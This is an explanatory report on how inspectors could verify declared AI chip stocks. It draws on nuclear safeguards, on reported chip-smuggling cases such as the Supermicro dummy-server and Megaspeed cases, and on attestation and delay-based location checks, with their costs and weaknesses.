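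Inspectors could check the mailbox entries against scales under the cylinders, which recorded weights every half hour, and footage from two cameras that watched all nine stations. A false entry would have had to agree with both. A radiation detector for checking the uranium in the pipes could not withstand temperatures of 85 °C, so the IAEA took samples from the piping and analyzed them in Vienna instead. At a data center, inspectors could similarly compare mailbox entries with camera footage and the power drawn by each rack.

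### Whether the visits surprise anyone

Many people may know about an inspection before it happens. Consultants who met at the IAEA in 1991 endorsed random inspections in principle but warned that the plans would be hard to keep confidential. The state also has to accept each inspector in advance, so it knows whose travel to watch.

At Westinghouse, the IAEA shortened the inspectors' journey. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a later account of the trial, notes that most of them came directly from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. Fishbone and colleagues add that the agency made "great efforts" to avoid early disclosure. This shows that inspectors can reach a cooperative American company unannounced, but it is weak evidence that they could do the same where a government controls the border and wants to know where they are going.

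If word of an inspection does leak, the mailbox offers little protection against borrowing when items have no reliable identifying numbers. An operator who declared 60 assemblies but has fewer can borrow enough to bring the count back to 60. As a partial remedy, Boyer and colleagues suggest cameras that the IAEA could switch on as an inspection begins, to catch an operator removing undeclared cylinders in the last hours before inspectors reach them. For chips, the cameras would also have to record arrivals.

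Nobody can say how often these methods have detected borrowed material. The IAEA acknowledged in 1985 that it had no well-defined numerical measure of its effectiveness, and that the share of diversions it detected could not serve as one. The trials are better evidence of the methods' cost and practicality than of their success against a determined cheat.

### How chips differ from uranium

Borrowing is a threat with both nuclear material and AI chips because the items are interchangeable and one company or government can control several sites that hold them. Chip inspectors can therefore use much the same combination of simultaneous counts, seals and unannounced visits as nuclear inspectors.

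Chips are easier to count than uranium powder, which has no serial numbers. Inspectors weigh and sample the powder, and some always appears to be missing because no measurement is exact. A state can hide a small diversion within that error. Chips can be counted exactly, so inspectors can detect even one missing from a declared 10,000. Each chip also has its own serial number, so an inspector at the borrowing site can recognize borrowed chips without a second team at the lending site.

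Many nuclear fuel assemblies have engraved serial numbers, but the IAEA warned that a factory could change a number and present the same assembly twice. It also did not consider the numbers reliable where staff could easily take an assembly apart and swap its rods. Staff could likewise swap the chips in a server, so inspectors would have to check the chips as well as the server itself.

Inspectors can identify uranium without relying on its label, because a detector can measure its characteristic radiation through the wall of a container. An idle chip gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors may have to open the server or switch it on to tell a real accelerator from a dummy.

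## Reported cases of moved, missing and faked stock

There is no public evidence that any state has moved chips between declared data centers to deceive treaty inspectors. The closest cases involve US export controls, under which companies need a license to sell Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Sellers and US officials sometimes visit buyers in other countries to check that they still have their chips. A buyer that has secretly sent its chips on to China then has to hide that they are missing, much as a cheating state would. Several of the cases below are allegations that people or companies involved deny.

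### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers that the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds around Nvidia's chips. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to buy servers for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Company-1 then had a shipping firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

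Customs records for Megaspeed, another large buyer in the region, imply an average price of about $34,000 per accelerator. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 accelerators, or roughly 9,000 eight-chip servers.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. The Justice Department's announcement and a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, give the following account of the alleged deception:

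1. Chang helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 seemed to have enough data-center space for all the servers it was buying.
2. He worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.
3. The conspirators put thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines, in the places where Company-1 supposedly stored its purchases. The real servers had already gone to China.
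4. In August 2025 Supermicro audited a warehouse that held some of the dummies.
5. Before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then repacked the dummies in Supermicro's boxes.

The warm air presumably softened the glue so that a sticker came off whole. Surveillance cameras filmed the pair at work, and the department has published some of the images. It did not say in its announcement whether the dummies fooled the inspectors or how much notice the inspectors had given, but the notice was evidently long enough for two people to relabel and repack machines by hand.

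Of all the cases, these two inspections come closest to counting the same hardware twice. The same dummies allegedly stood in for missing servers at both inspections, about four months apart, and new stickers could have made them pass as different machines the second time.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027 and that Sun's four counts include obstruction of justice. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company too. Sun's plea is strong evidence that someone diverted servers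 and tried to hide it, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

### Data centers taken apart after the inspection

Smugglers may not need replicas if inspectors come only once. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers had installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and waited for them to pass inspection. They then allegedly took the servers apart and shipped them to China for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

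The report relied on six unnamed sources and concerned several thousand Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched. The company has a commercial interest in playing down the problem, since tighter controls would reduce its sales, but unnamed sources are much weaker evidence than a guilty plea and camera footage.

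Dismantling the sites would have been fairly easy. Three thousand chips fill 375 eight-chip servers, and 100 people working at the medium pace assumed earlier could remove those servers from their racks in about five hours.

If the report is right, the inspectors saw genuine chips with the right serial numbers, where the buyer had said they would be. Their mistake was to treat one visit as evidence about the months that followed. Unlike a state that brings its chips back for each inspection, these smugglers apparently had to pass only one, so they could send the chips away for good.

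The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions cases in which smugglers removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection but left the servers behind. An inspector who came back and counted servers from the aisle would get the right number and not notice that the accelerators were gone.

### Chips that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia did not see

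Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and quickly became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg counted from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 of these chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025 (summarized in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?*, 2025). More than half were Blackwells.

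Nvidia staff who inspected Megaspeed's data centers saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. That would leave more than 60,000 elsewhere. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips stored there accounted for the rest.

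Nvidia's public statements became slightly weaker within a month. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips were "where they are supposed to be", but in mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

At least part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to start. A company that bought early to avoid new rules could have more chips than its data centers could hold. The customs figures may also be too high. If Megaspeed shipped chips from Malaysia to Indonesia, they would appear in both countries' import records, and adding the two totals would count them twice. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

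The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* adds that the company's data centers appear to serve Chinese customers remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. So Chinese demand alone does not show that any chips left Southeast Asia.

The warehouse visits would settle the matter only if Nvidia's staff had recorded serial numbers, or had counted the chips in the warehouses and the data centers at about the same time. Otherwise Megaspeed could have shown them the same chips in two places. There is no report that it did. Megaspeed presumably knew when the visits would happen, since a seller cannot normally enter a customer's building uninvited.

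Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, quotes an unnamed Indonesian official who said that police made an unannounced search of the company's local premises earlier in the year at the FBI's request. According to the official, they found no GPUs, only server racks that looked as if nobody had ever unpacked them. An empty site breaks no rule unless the company has declared chips there, so the search shows little about where the chips were.

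According to the official, investigators believe that much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. Jets could have carried only a small part of it. An eight-chip server weighs 130 kg, so the servers for 60,000 chips would weigh nearly 1,000 tonnes and take more than 300 flights at three tonnes each.

US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia later barred the company from buying more, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the ban (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). At the average price above, that would be about 23,000 accelerators. A seller's count of a buyer's chips can therefore go out of date quickly if the buyer has other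 suppliers.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may ship to them without a license (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The department acted on suspicion that chips were going to China, a lower standard than proof in court. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The company has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A careful audit could narrow the gap in the figures, but a company that schedules its own audit can take as long as it wants to prepare. Outsiders would learn more if they chose the dates and which chips to check.

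### A serial number in a loan document

In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Its reporters had found the rack's serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made the rack, said it had traced the numbers to equipment it shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 (AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026)). Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. It did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

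The documents were financing records that listed the rack as security for a $14 million loan, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is good but not conclusive. The loan record shows only that the borrower listed a serial number, which a dishonest borrower could copy from an invoice for a rack it does not have. Gigabyte's match confirms that the number belongs to a real rack sold in another country, but not where that rack is now. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same machine.

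Reuters separately found central bank records showing that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million in AI equipment to raise money. The records list much of that equipment at the same data center. A clerical error in one document is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Neither Gigabyte nor any government is reported to have inspected the Malaysian customer. Gigabyte relied on written assurances that buyers would not divert servers, and it told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed firms. Serial numbers often reveal where a machine went only after the fact, as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out, and in this case it took about a year.

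The serial number was useful because the borrower had a reason to give the correct one. A lender wants to identify the machine it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. The people who attached the stickers in the warehouse allegedly wanted to mislead whoever read them. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to serial numbers in loan agreements, insurance policies and repair requests than to numbers a site's owner prepared for them.

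Repair requests may be scarce, however. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). This policy makes smuggled machines less useful, but it also gives their users no reason to send Nvidia the serial numbers.

Tracing hardware across borders is slower when each government holds only part of the record. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving Dell and Supermicro servers that had gone to Malaysia. It had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help finding out where the servers ended up, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). If an agreement required a shared register of chip locations, inspectors could start from that register.

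### Which countermeasures would have worked

The table applies the countermeasures from earlier sections to these cases, assuming that the reports and allegations are true.

| Deception | Another visit, without warning | Serial numbers checked against a site's list | Attestation from a sample of machines | Seals or cameras from the time of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers with false stickers | Works only if the stickers are not ready | Fails if the stickers match the list | Works | Work, because the real servers cannot leave unnoticed |
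| Data center dismantled after passing inspection | Works | Works only on a later visit | Works only on a later visit | Work |
| Accelerators removed from servers that stay in place | Works if inspectors look inside | Works on a later visit if inspectors read the chips' own numbers | Works on a later visit | Work if someone would notice an opened server |
| Rack sold to Malaysia and used in Shanghai | Works at the Malaysian site | Works at either site | Works at the Malaysian site if the rack is gone | Work |

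Any test that requires a working chip would have exposed the dummies. If only half of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, inspectors who tested five at random would have a 97% chance of choosing at least one. Boxed servers have no power or network connection, so inspectors could choose a few boxes themselves and stay with them while they are carried to a test bench.

Electricity records would have been an easier way to check the false leases. At about a kilowatt per chip, 74,000 accelerators need roughly 74 MW, and a lease does not show that a building has ever used that much power. Company-1 could have answered that its servers were still in storage. An agreement on chips could limit this excuse by requiring owners to install chips within a set time or let inspectors seal them.

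The dummies were already in the warehouse, but a short-notice inspection would have left less time to change their stickers. If each of two people needed ten minutes per dummy, they could relabel about 100 in an eight-hour day. An inspector who arrived unannounced with a list of several hundred serial numbers might have found many that did not match.

Numbered seals on the boxes would have helped catch anyone who reused the dummies. If Supermicro's auditors had sealed the boxes they counted in August, Sun and his colleague would have had to break the seals to change the stickers inside. In December, the Commerce Department's inspectors could have looked for broken seals, or for August's seal numbers on boxes whose serial numbers had changed. The company and the department would have needed to share their records for this to work.

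The simplest test for Megaspeed is to ask to see particular chips. An inspector would draw serial numbers at random from the sellers' records, and Megaspeed would have to produce those chips on the spot, with genuine labels. If 60,000 of 68,000 Blackwells were missing, an inspector who asked for two chips would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 were missing, the inspector would need to ask for about 200 chips to have a 95% chance.

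The choice of inspector also matters. Supermicro was auditing its own customer, and Nvidia was visiting a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Both had reasons to obey the law, but both would lose sales if they found a problem. Someone inside the selling company could exploit this by arranging a "friendly" auditor, as allegedly happened. An international inspectorate would not have the same commercial interest, and it could choose inspectors by lot shortly before each visit.

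### What a state could do that smugglers could not

None of these cases involves borrowing chips from another site to replace missing ones, but that is weak evidence that borrowing is difficult. Company-1 had allegedly sent its servers to China, so it may have had few genuine ones left to show. A state with many well-stocked data centers could borrow real chips instead of using replicas.

A state could also suppress much of the evidence that exposed these cases or raised suspicion. Reporters compared customs records with Nvidia's counts and searched Chinese loan documents, while US prosecutors obtained surveillance footage from a warehouse. A government running the deception could restrict access to its customs data, loan registers and cameras, and punish people who spoke to journalists. It would have less control over the records of foreign chipmakers and suppliers, which is a reason to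 base each country's declared total on those records where possible.

The known cases are probably only part of the total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly named. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months of 2025.

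The Supermicro case gives some idea of how long a deception can last when checks are weak. Prosecutors say the scheme began in 2024 and that servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Supermicro's auditors saw the dummy servers that August, and the conspirators were still relabeling them for the Commerce Department's check in December.

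## Tests of electronic identity and location checks

Attestation is much harder to fake than a printed serial number. Nvidia's recent data-center chips each hold a unique secret key and use it to sign replies to electronic challenges. An inspectorate could in principle check every declared chip in a country within minutes, without sending inspectors. Establishing where a chip was when it replied is harder, and the tests so far have been small.

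### How a chip proves its identity

The chip signs a message with its secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip, confirming that its public key belongs to a genuine chip.

One check goes as follows:

1. The inspectorate picks a new random number and sends it to the server that holds the chip.
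2. The chip adds the number to a short report on its identity and software, and signs the report with its secret key.
3. The server sends back the signed report and the chip's certificate.
4. The inspectorate checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, which shows that the public key is genuine.
5. It uses the public key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the report contains the number it sent.
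6. It looks up the chip in the register to see which site the chip belongs to.

An electronic identity check includes a random number because a state could otherwise record one good reply and replay it after removing the chip. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of a completed check, including the random number, the hardware model, a unique device identifier and whether secure boot is on. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved software.

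Cloud companies already use attestation to show customers that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. CENSUS's security study *Challenging the boundaries of CC* tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s. The main steps worked as expected, but outsiders could not verify some of the firmware that the proof depends on, and the design concentrates trust in the vendors.

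A government with power over a chipmaker could have it certify keys for chips that do not exist, which is a serious problem between rival states. If China declared chips made by Huawei, for example, the United States would have to rely on a Chinese company's certificates. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by recording each chip's public key during a first physical count and accepting new keys only after another visit.

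Ordinary outages can also disrupt these checks. Intel's *GPU attestation* describes a service that forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia's verification service, and warns that the random number may expire if Nvidia's service is slow. An inspectorate would do better to check the signatures itself, so that a fault at Nvidia would not make thousands of chips appear to be missing.

### Challenging every declared chip at once

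In the earlier example, a state has declared 200,000 chips at 20 sites and diverted 20,000 of them to a hidden project. Suppose the inspectorate sends each declared chip a random number at noon and requires a signed reply by 12:10. Each chip can sign only with its own key, so a chip at site C cannot also reply for one missing from site A. If the diverted chips are offline, 20,000 replies will be missing.

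The challenge inspects all 20 sites at once, without any travel. A leak would help the state only if it came many hours ahead. The challenge also works against recall, since even in the fastest estimate a state would need about 16 hours to get 10,000 returned chips running. The inspectorate could repeat the challenge at random times every day.

Challenging the sites one after another would be much weaker than challenging them all at once. If inspectors challenged site A on Monday and site C on Thursday, the hidden project could use C's chips on Monday and A's on Thursday.

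But the state can get around the challenge fairly easily by connecting the hidden building to the internet and forwarding the random numbers to the diverted chips, which sign them as usual. All 200,000 replies arrive on time. They show that the chips exist and that the state can still reach them, but not where they are. The inspectorate therefore also has to establish where each reply came from.

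Inspectors also have to decide how many missing replies to accept, because a few chips will always be off. If they tolerated 2%, the state could hide 4,000 chips among those that didn't reply. If every chip had to reply at least once a week, the state would have to keep swapping the hidden ones. Few chips should stop replying permanently. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year.

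### Turning delay into distance

GPS is of little use here because its signals are easy to imitate and too weak to get through a data center's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne proposed instead that a server at a known place, called a landmark, send the chip a challenge and time its reply.

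Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. Because the signal has to go out and back, each extra millisecond allows the chip to be another 100 km away. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and the chip spends p of them signing its reply, the chip can be at most

100 × (t − p) km

from the landmark. A reply that arrives after 5 ms from a chip that needs 1 ms to sign it puts the chip within 400 km.

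The reply time gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Congestion and indirect routes can delay a nearby chip's reply, but no chip can reply sooner than light could make the round trip. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, in case the state had a link faster than ordinary fiber. This raises the limit from 100 to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

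Network congestion could cause false alarms, but inspectors can repeat the challenge and keep the shortest response time. If only one attempt in ten avoided congestion, 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that did.

With several landmarks, inspectors can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that calculate the chip's most likely position from all the delays. Circles are safer for a treaty because a state that deliberately slows some replies can only make the circles larger, whereas it can shift the calculated position toward the place it has declared.

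### Sites 30, 300 and 3,000 km apart

How precisely delay locates a chip depends mostly on how close the landmark is. Suppose the state says a chip is at site A, but it is in a hidden building 30, 300 or 3,000 km away. Assume that, after subtracting the signing time, an honest round trip between site A and the landmark takes 8 ms if the landmark is 500 km away, 1.5 ms if it is 50 km away, and 0.1 ms if it is inside the building at site A. The inspectors reject any slower reply. The table assumes the best case for the state, in which the hidden building is on the landmark's side of site A and the connection is perfectly straight.

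| Distance from site A to the hidden building | Landmark 500 km from A | Landmark 50 km from A | Landmark inside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable if the signing time is steady |
| 300 km | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| 3,000 km | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |

The results are the same if signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A hidden building 300 km from site A, for example, is at least 250 km from the nearer landmark, so a reply would take at least 1.7 ms.

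CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the precision of location checks at about 50 miles (80 km), which is enough to distinguish sites 300 km apart but not 30 km apart. The group campaigns for these checks, so it is unlikely to have understated their precision.

An error of 80 km is usually harmless for export controls, because the question is which country a chip is in. It matters much more for double counting, because a state could pass these checks by putting its hidden building in the same city as the declared site.

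To rule that out, the inspectorate needs a landmark at the site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that precision can be very high when the landmark is very close to the device. Thirty kilometers of fiber adds 0.3 ms to a round trip, while 100 meters of cable inside a building adds 0.001 ms. But the chip's signing time must vary by less than about 0.2 ms, or the variation will hide the extra distance.

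*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes timing the network and the signing separately to reduce false alarms. The quick part of the exchange would still have to depend on the chip's secret. Otherwise, any cheap computer at site A could respond to it while the real chip signed from somewhere else.

A local landmark also works at sites with no outside connection. Trade associations object that many data centers keep their machines off the internet. A sealed landmark inside such a building could challenge the chips at random times and store the signed replies until the next inspection, as sealed cameras would store their footage.

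Operators may worry about revealing precise locations, although a state that has declared its sites has already revealed where they are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a device could measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it was in an allowed area. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, includes a cryptographic proof for the same purpose.

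### Tests on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe a rudimentary prototype that researchers have built for the H100. According to Transformer, it used the key already inside the chip and ran its landmarks on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service. This suggests that a landmark network would not need special hardware. Neither account gives an accuracy figure, so the prototype is evidence that the exchange works but provides little evidence about whether it can tell two sites apart.

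In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software estimates a chip's rough location by timing signals between the chip and Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia plans to publish the code so that outside security researchers can examine it, according to Fudzilla, a technology news site. The software will come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier ones, although Nvidia was also looking at older models (PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities*). In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described it as in development.

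Nvidia presents this software as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs, and customers would choose whether to install it, so a treaty would have to make it compulsory. The other side might also object to landmarks owned by an American company, so an inspectorate would probably want its own.

The most informative trial is in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which located a GPU in a commercial cloud without special access to the machine. The test measured round-trip times to internet measuring stations with published coordinates and used the times to draw a circle around each station. It then checked the true location and 11 false ones at data centers around the world against these circles. It accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones.

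The method failed to rule out two false locations, and a state that knew where the stations were could choose a false location that would pass. One of the 169 stations that responded reported a reply impossibly fast for its listed location, evidently because the listing was wrong. The method discarded that station because it disagreed with the others. A wrong listing would be much harder to spot with only two or three stations, so an inspectorate should confirm each station's coordinates itself.

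Estimated costs are low but vary with the number of landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmarks. At $25,000 a year each, placing one landmark at every one of the 335 to 1,325 large data centers would cost about $8 million to $33 million a year, excluding seals and visits.

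### The Chip Security Act

A proposed US law may soon bring these methods into large-scale use. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, but it was not yet law as of December 5, 2026.

The bill's supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican sponsor, offered a version as an amendment to the House defense bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills expected in the Senate version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip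 Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed to add three export bills, apparently including this one. Congress had not yet released the final text.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Both statements could be true if Nvidia meant that it could write the software and the association meant that nobody had tried it on millions of chips.

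The bill could be satisfied without delay-based location checks. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepts certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the wording does allow predictable audits, which the Commerce Department could rule out by requiring surprise visits.

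Even with strict rules, the law would cover only exported chips, not chips inside the United States or those that Chinese companies make. It could still show how often chips fail to reply even when their owners follow the rules, and how well landmarks work across many countries.

### Copied keys, false delays and silent chips

The most serious weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. Another machine at site A could then use the key to impersonate the missing chip, replying from the right place and with the right delay. The state would have to extract a separate key for each missing chip, so the expense and difficulty of each extraction matter a great deal.

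A company that smuggles chips might find this too difficult, but a government has much greater resources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states will probably be able to get around checks built into chips until hardware security improves substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates location software as feasible in the near term but finds that strongly tamper-resistant versions still need research.

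A possible remedy is to identify the chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which make chips of the same model behave slightly differently. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) use these differences as a fingerprint in place of the key. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. An inspectorate would need that accuracy among many thousands of chips. If even one in 10,000 pairs of chips had matching fingerprints, a chip at a site with 10,000 chips would match about one other on average.

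A state might also manipulate the delays with private high-speed lines, which Avellar and Grunewald warn could make a distant chip seem closer. Signals on these lines cannot travel faster than light, but they can avoid delays that inspectors allow for on slower connections. If inspectors allow a margin of 2 ms for detours and equipment, and a direct line needs only 0.5 ms of it, the chip can be 150 km farther away than they think. Inspectors need smaller margins for landmarks close to the declared sites.

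The state could instead attack a landmark and falsify its measurements. The inspectorate would therefore have to put a seal on any landmark located in a data center and check the seal from time to time.

A chip that is switched off, in a box or on a truck cannot reply to a remote challenge, so inspectors would still need the rules discussed earlier for chips in transit and in storage: advance notice of transfers, seals and a deadline for installation.

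### What inspectors can add on site

Inspectors in a server room can confirm that a chip is there with very little equipment. They choose a server, unplug its network cables and send the random number through their own cable. If they have also checked for hidden wireless links, nothing outside the room can reply. As with serial numbers, testing a few dozen chips in different servers would usually be enough to reveal a large shortfall.

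Inspectors can also open the server to see whether a real accelerator is producing the reply or another device is using a copied key. This makes key extraction much less useful, because the state would have to disguise the substitute device well enough to pass close inspection.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin immediately, while location checks built into chips probably need better protection against tampering first. Remote challenges could still make early visits more effective. For example, if 300 of a site's chips failed to reply on Tuesday morning, inspectors would know which servers to ask to see that afternoon.

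Someone also has to look for chips that were never registered. The inspectorate can challenge only the keys it knows about, so even if every reply is correct, there could still be many unregistered chips nearby.

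## Proposals for inspecting AI data centers, and what they would cost

Several groups have designed inspections of AI chips for different purposes, such as catching forbidden training runs or enforcing US export controls. All of these designs would stop some attempts to deceive inspectors by moving chips, but most would leave a state enough time to bring back chips it has hidden.

### Naming chips at random

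Shavit's random checks for forbidden training runs rely on built-in software that occasionally saves a snapshot of the AI model a chip is training. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove a violation.

To catch a run with probability p, inspectors need to examine at least

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−f·m)))] × m/T

chips in each monitoring period of m days. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the owner has, and f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day. H/aT is therefore the number of chips the run needs, and dividing it by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The factor 1 − e^(−f·m) is the chance that one of these chips saved a snapshot during the period.

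Shavit's table includes a training run the size of PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 with 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing it in 30 days would take about 990 H100s, or 1% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors would need to examine about 2,980 of that owner's chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. For an owner with 10 million chips, inspectors would need to examine about 299,000 a year.

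The formula has no term for the delay between naming a chip and examining it, so it assumes the chip does not change in that time. Snapshots travel with the chip, so fetching it from a hidden building would not by itself protect the state from detection. But the state could have disabled the snapshot software there, and with a day or two to prepare, it might restore the software and forge an innocent record. Shavit expects most attacks of this kind to leave physical damage that inspectors can find. If an attack leaves none, examining more chips will not help.

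Identifying each site's chips by number prevents borrowing, since a chip from another site would have the wrong number. Baker uses the same idea to find chips missing from a site. His rules would allow chips only in factories, data centers, storage, destruction facilities and, for a limited time, in transit. He also proposes inspections at short notice and on random dates, with watched exits and video cameras.

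This combination would stop most covering moves. Cameras would show hidden chips coming back, even though the chips' numbers are right. Without cameras, inspectors would have to give very short notice, about two hours by the earlier estimates if the state had hidden 1,000 chips 30 km away.

### Gathering chips in monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, relies on continuous monitoring. At declared sites, this could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If a state had too many sites to monitor, the international body could order it to use fewer. Once the cameras and inspectors were in place, it would be very hard to secretly move chips between sites so that they were counted twice.

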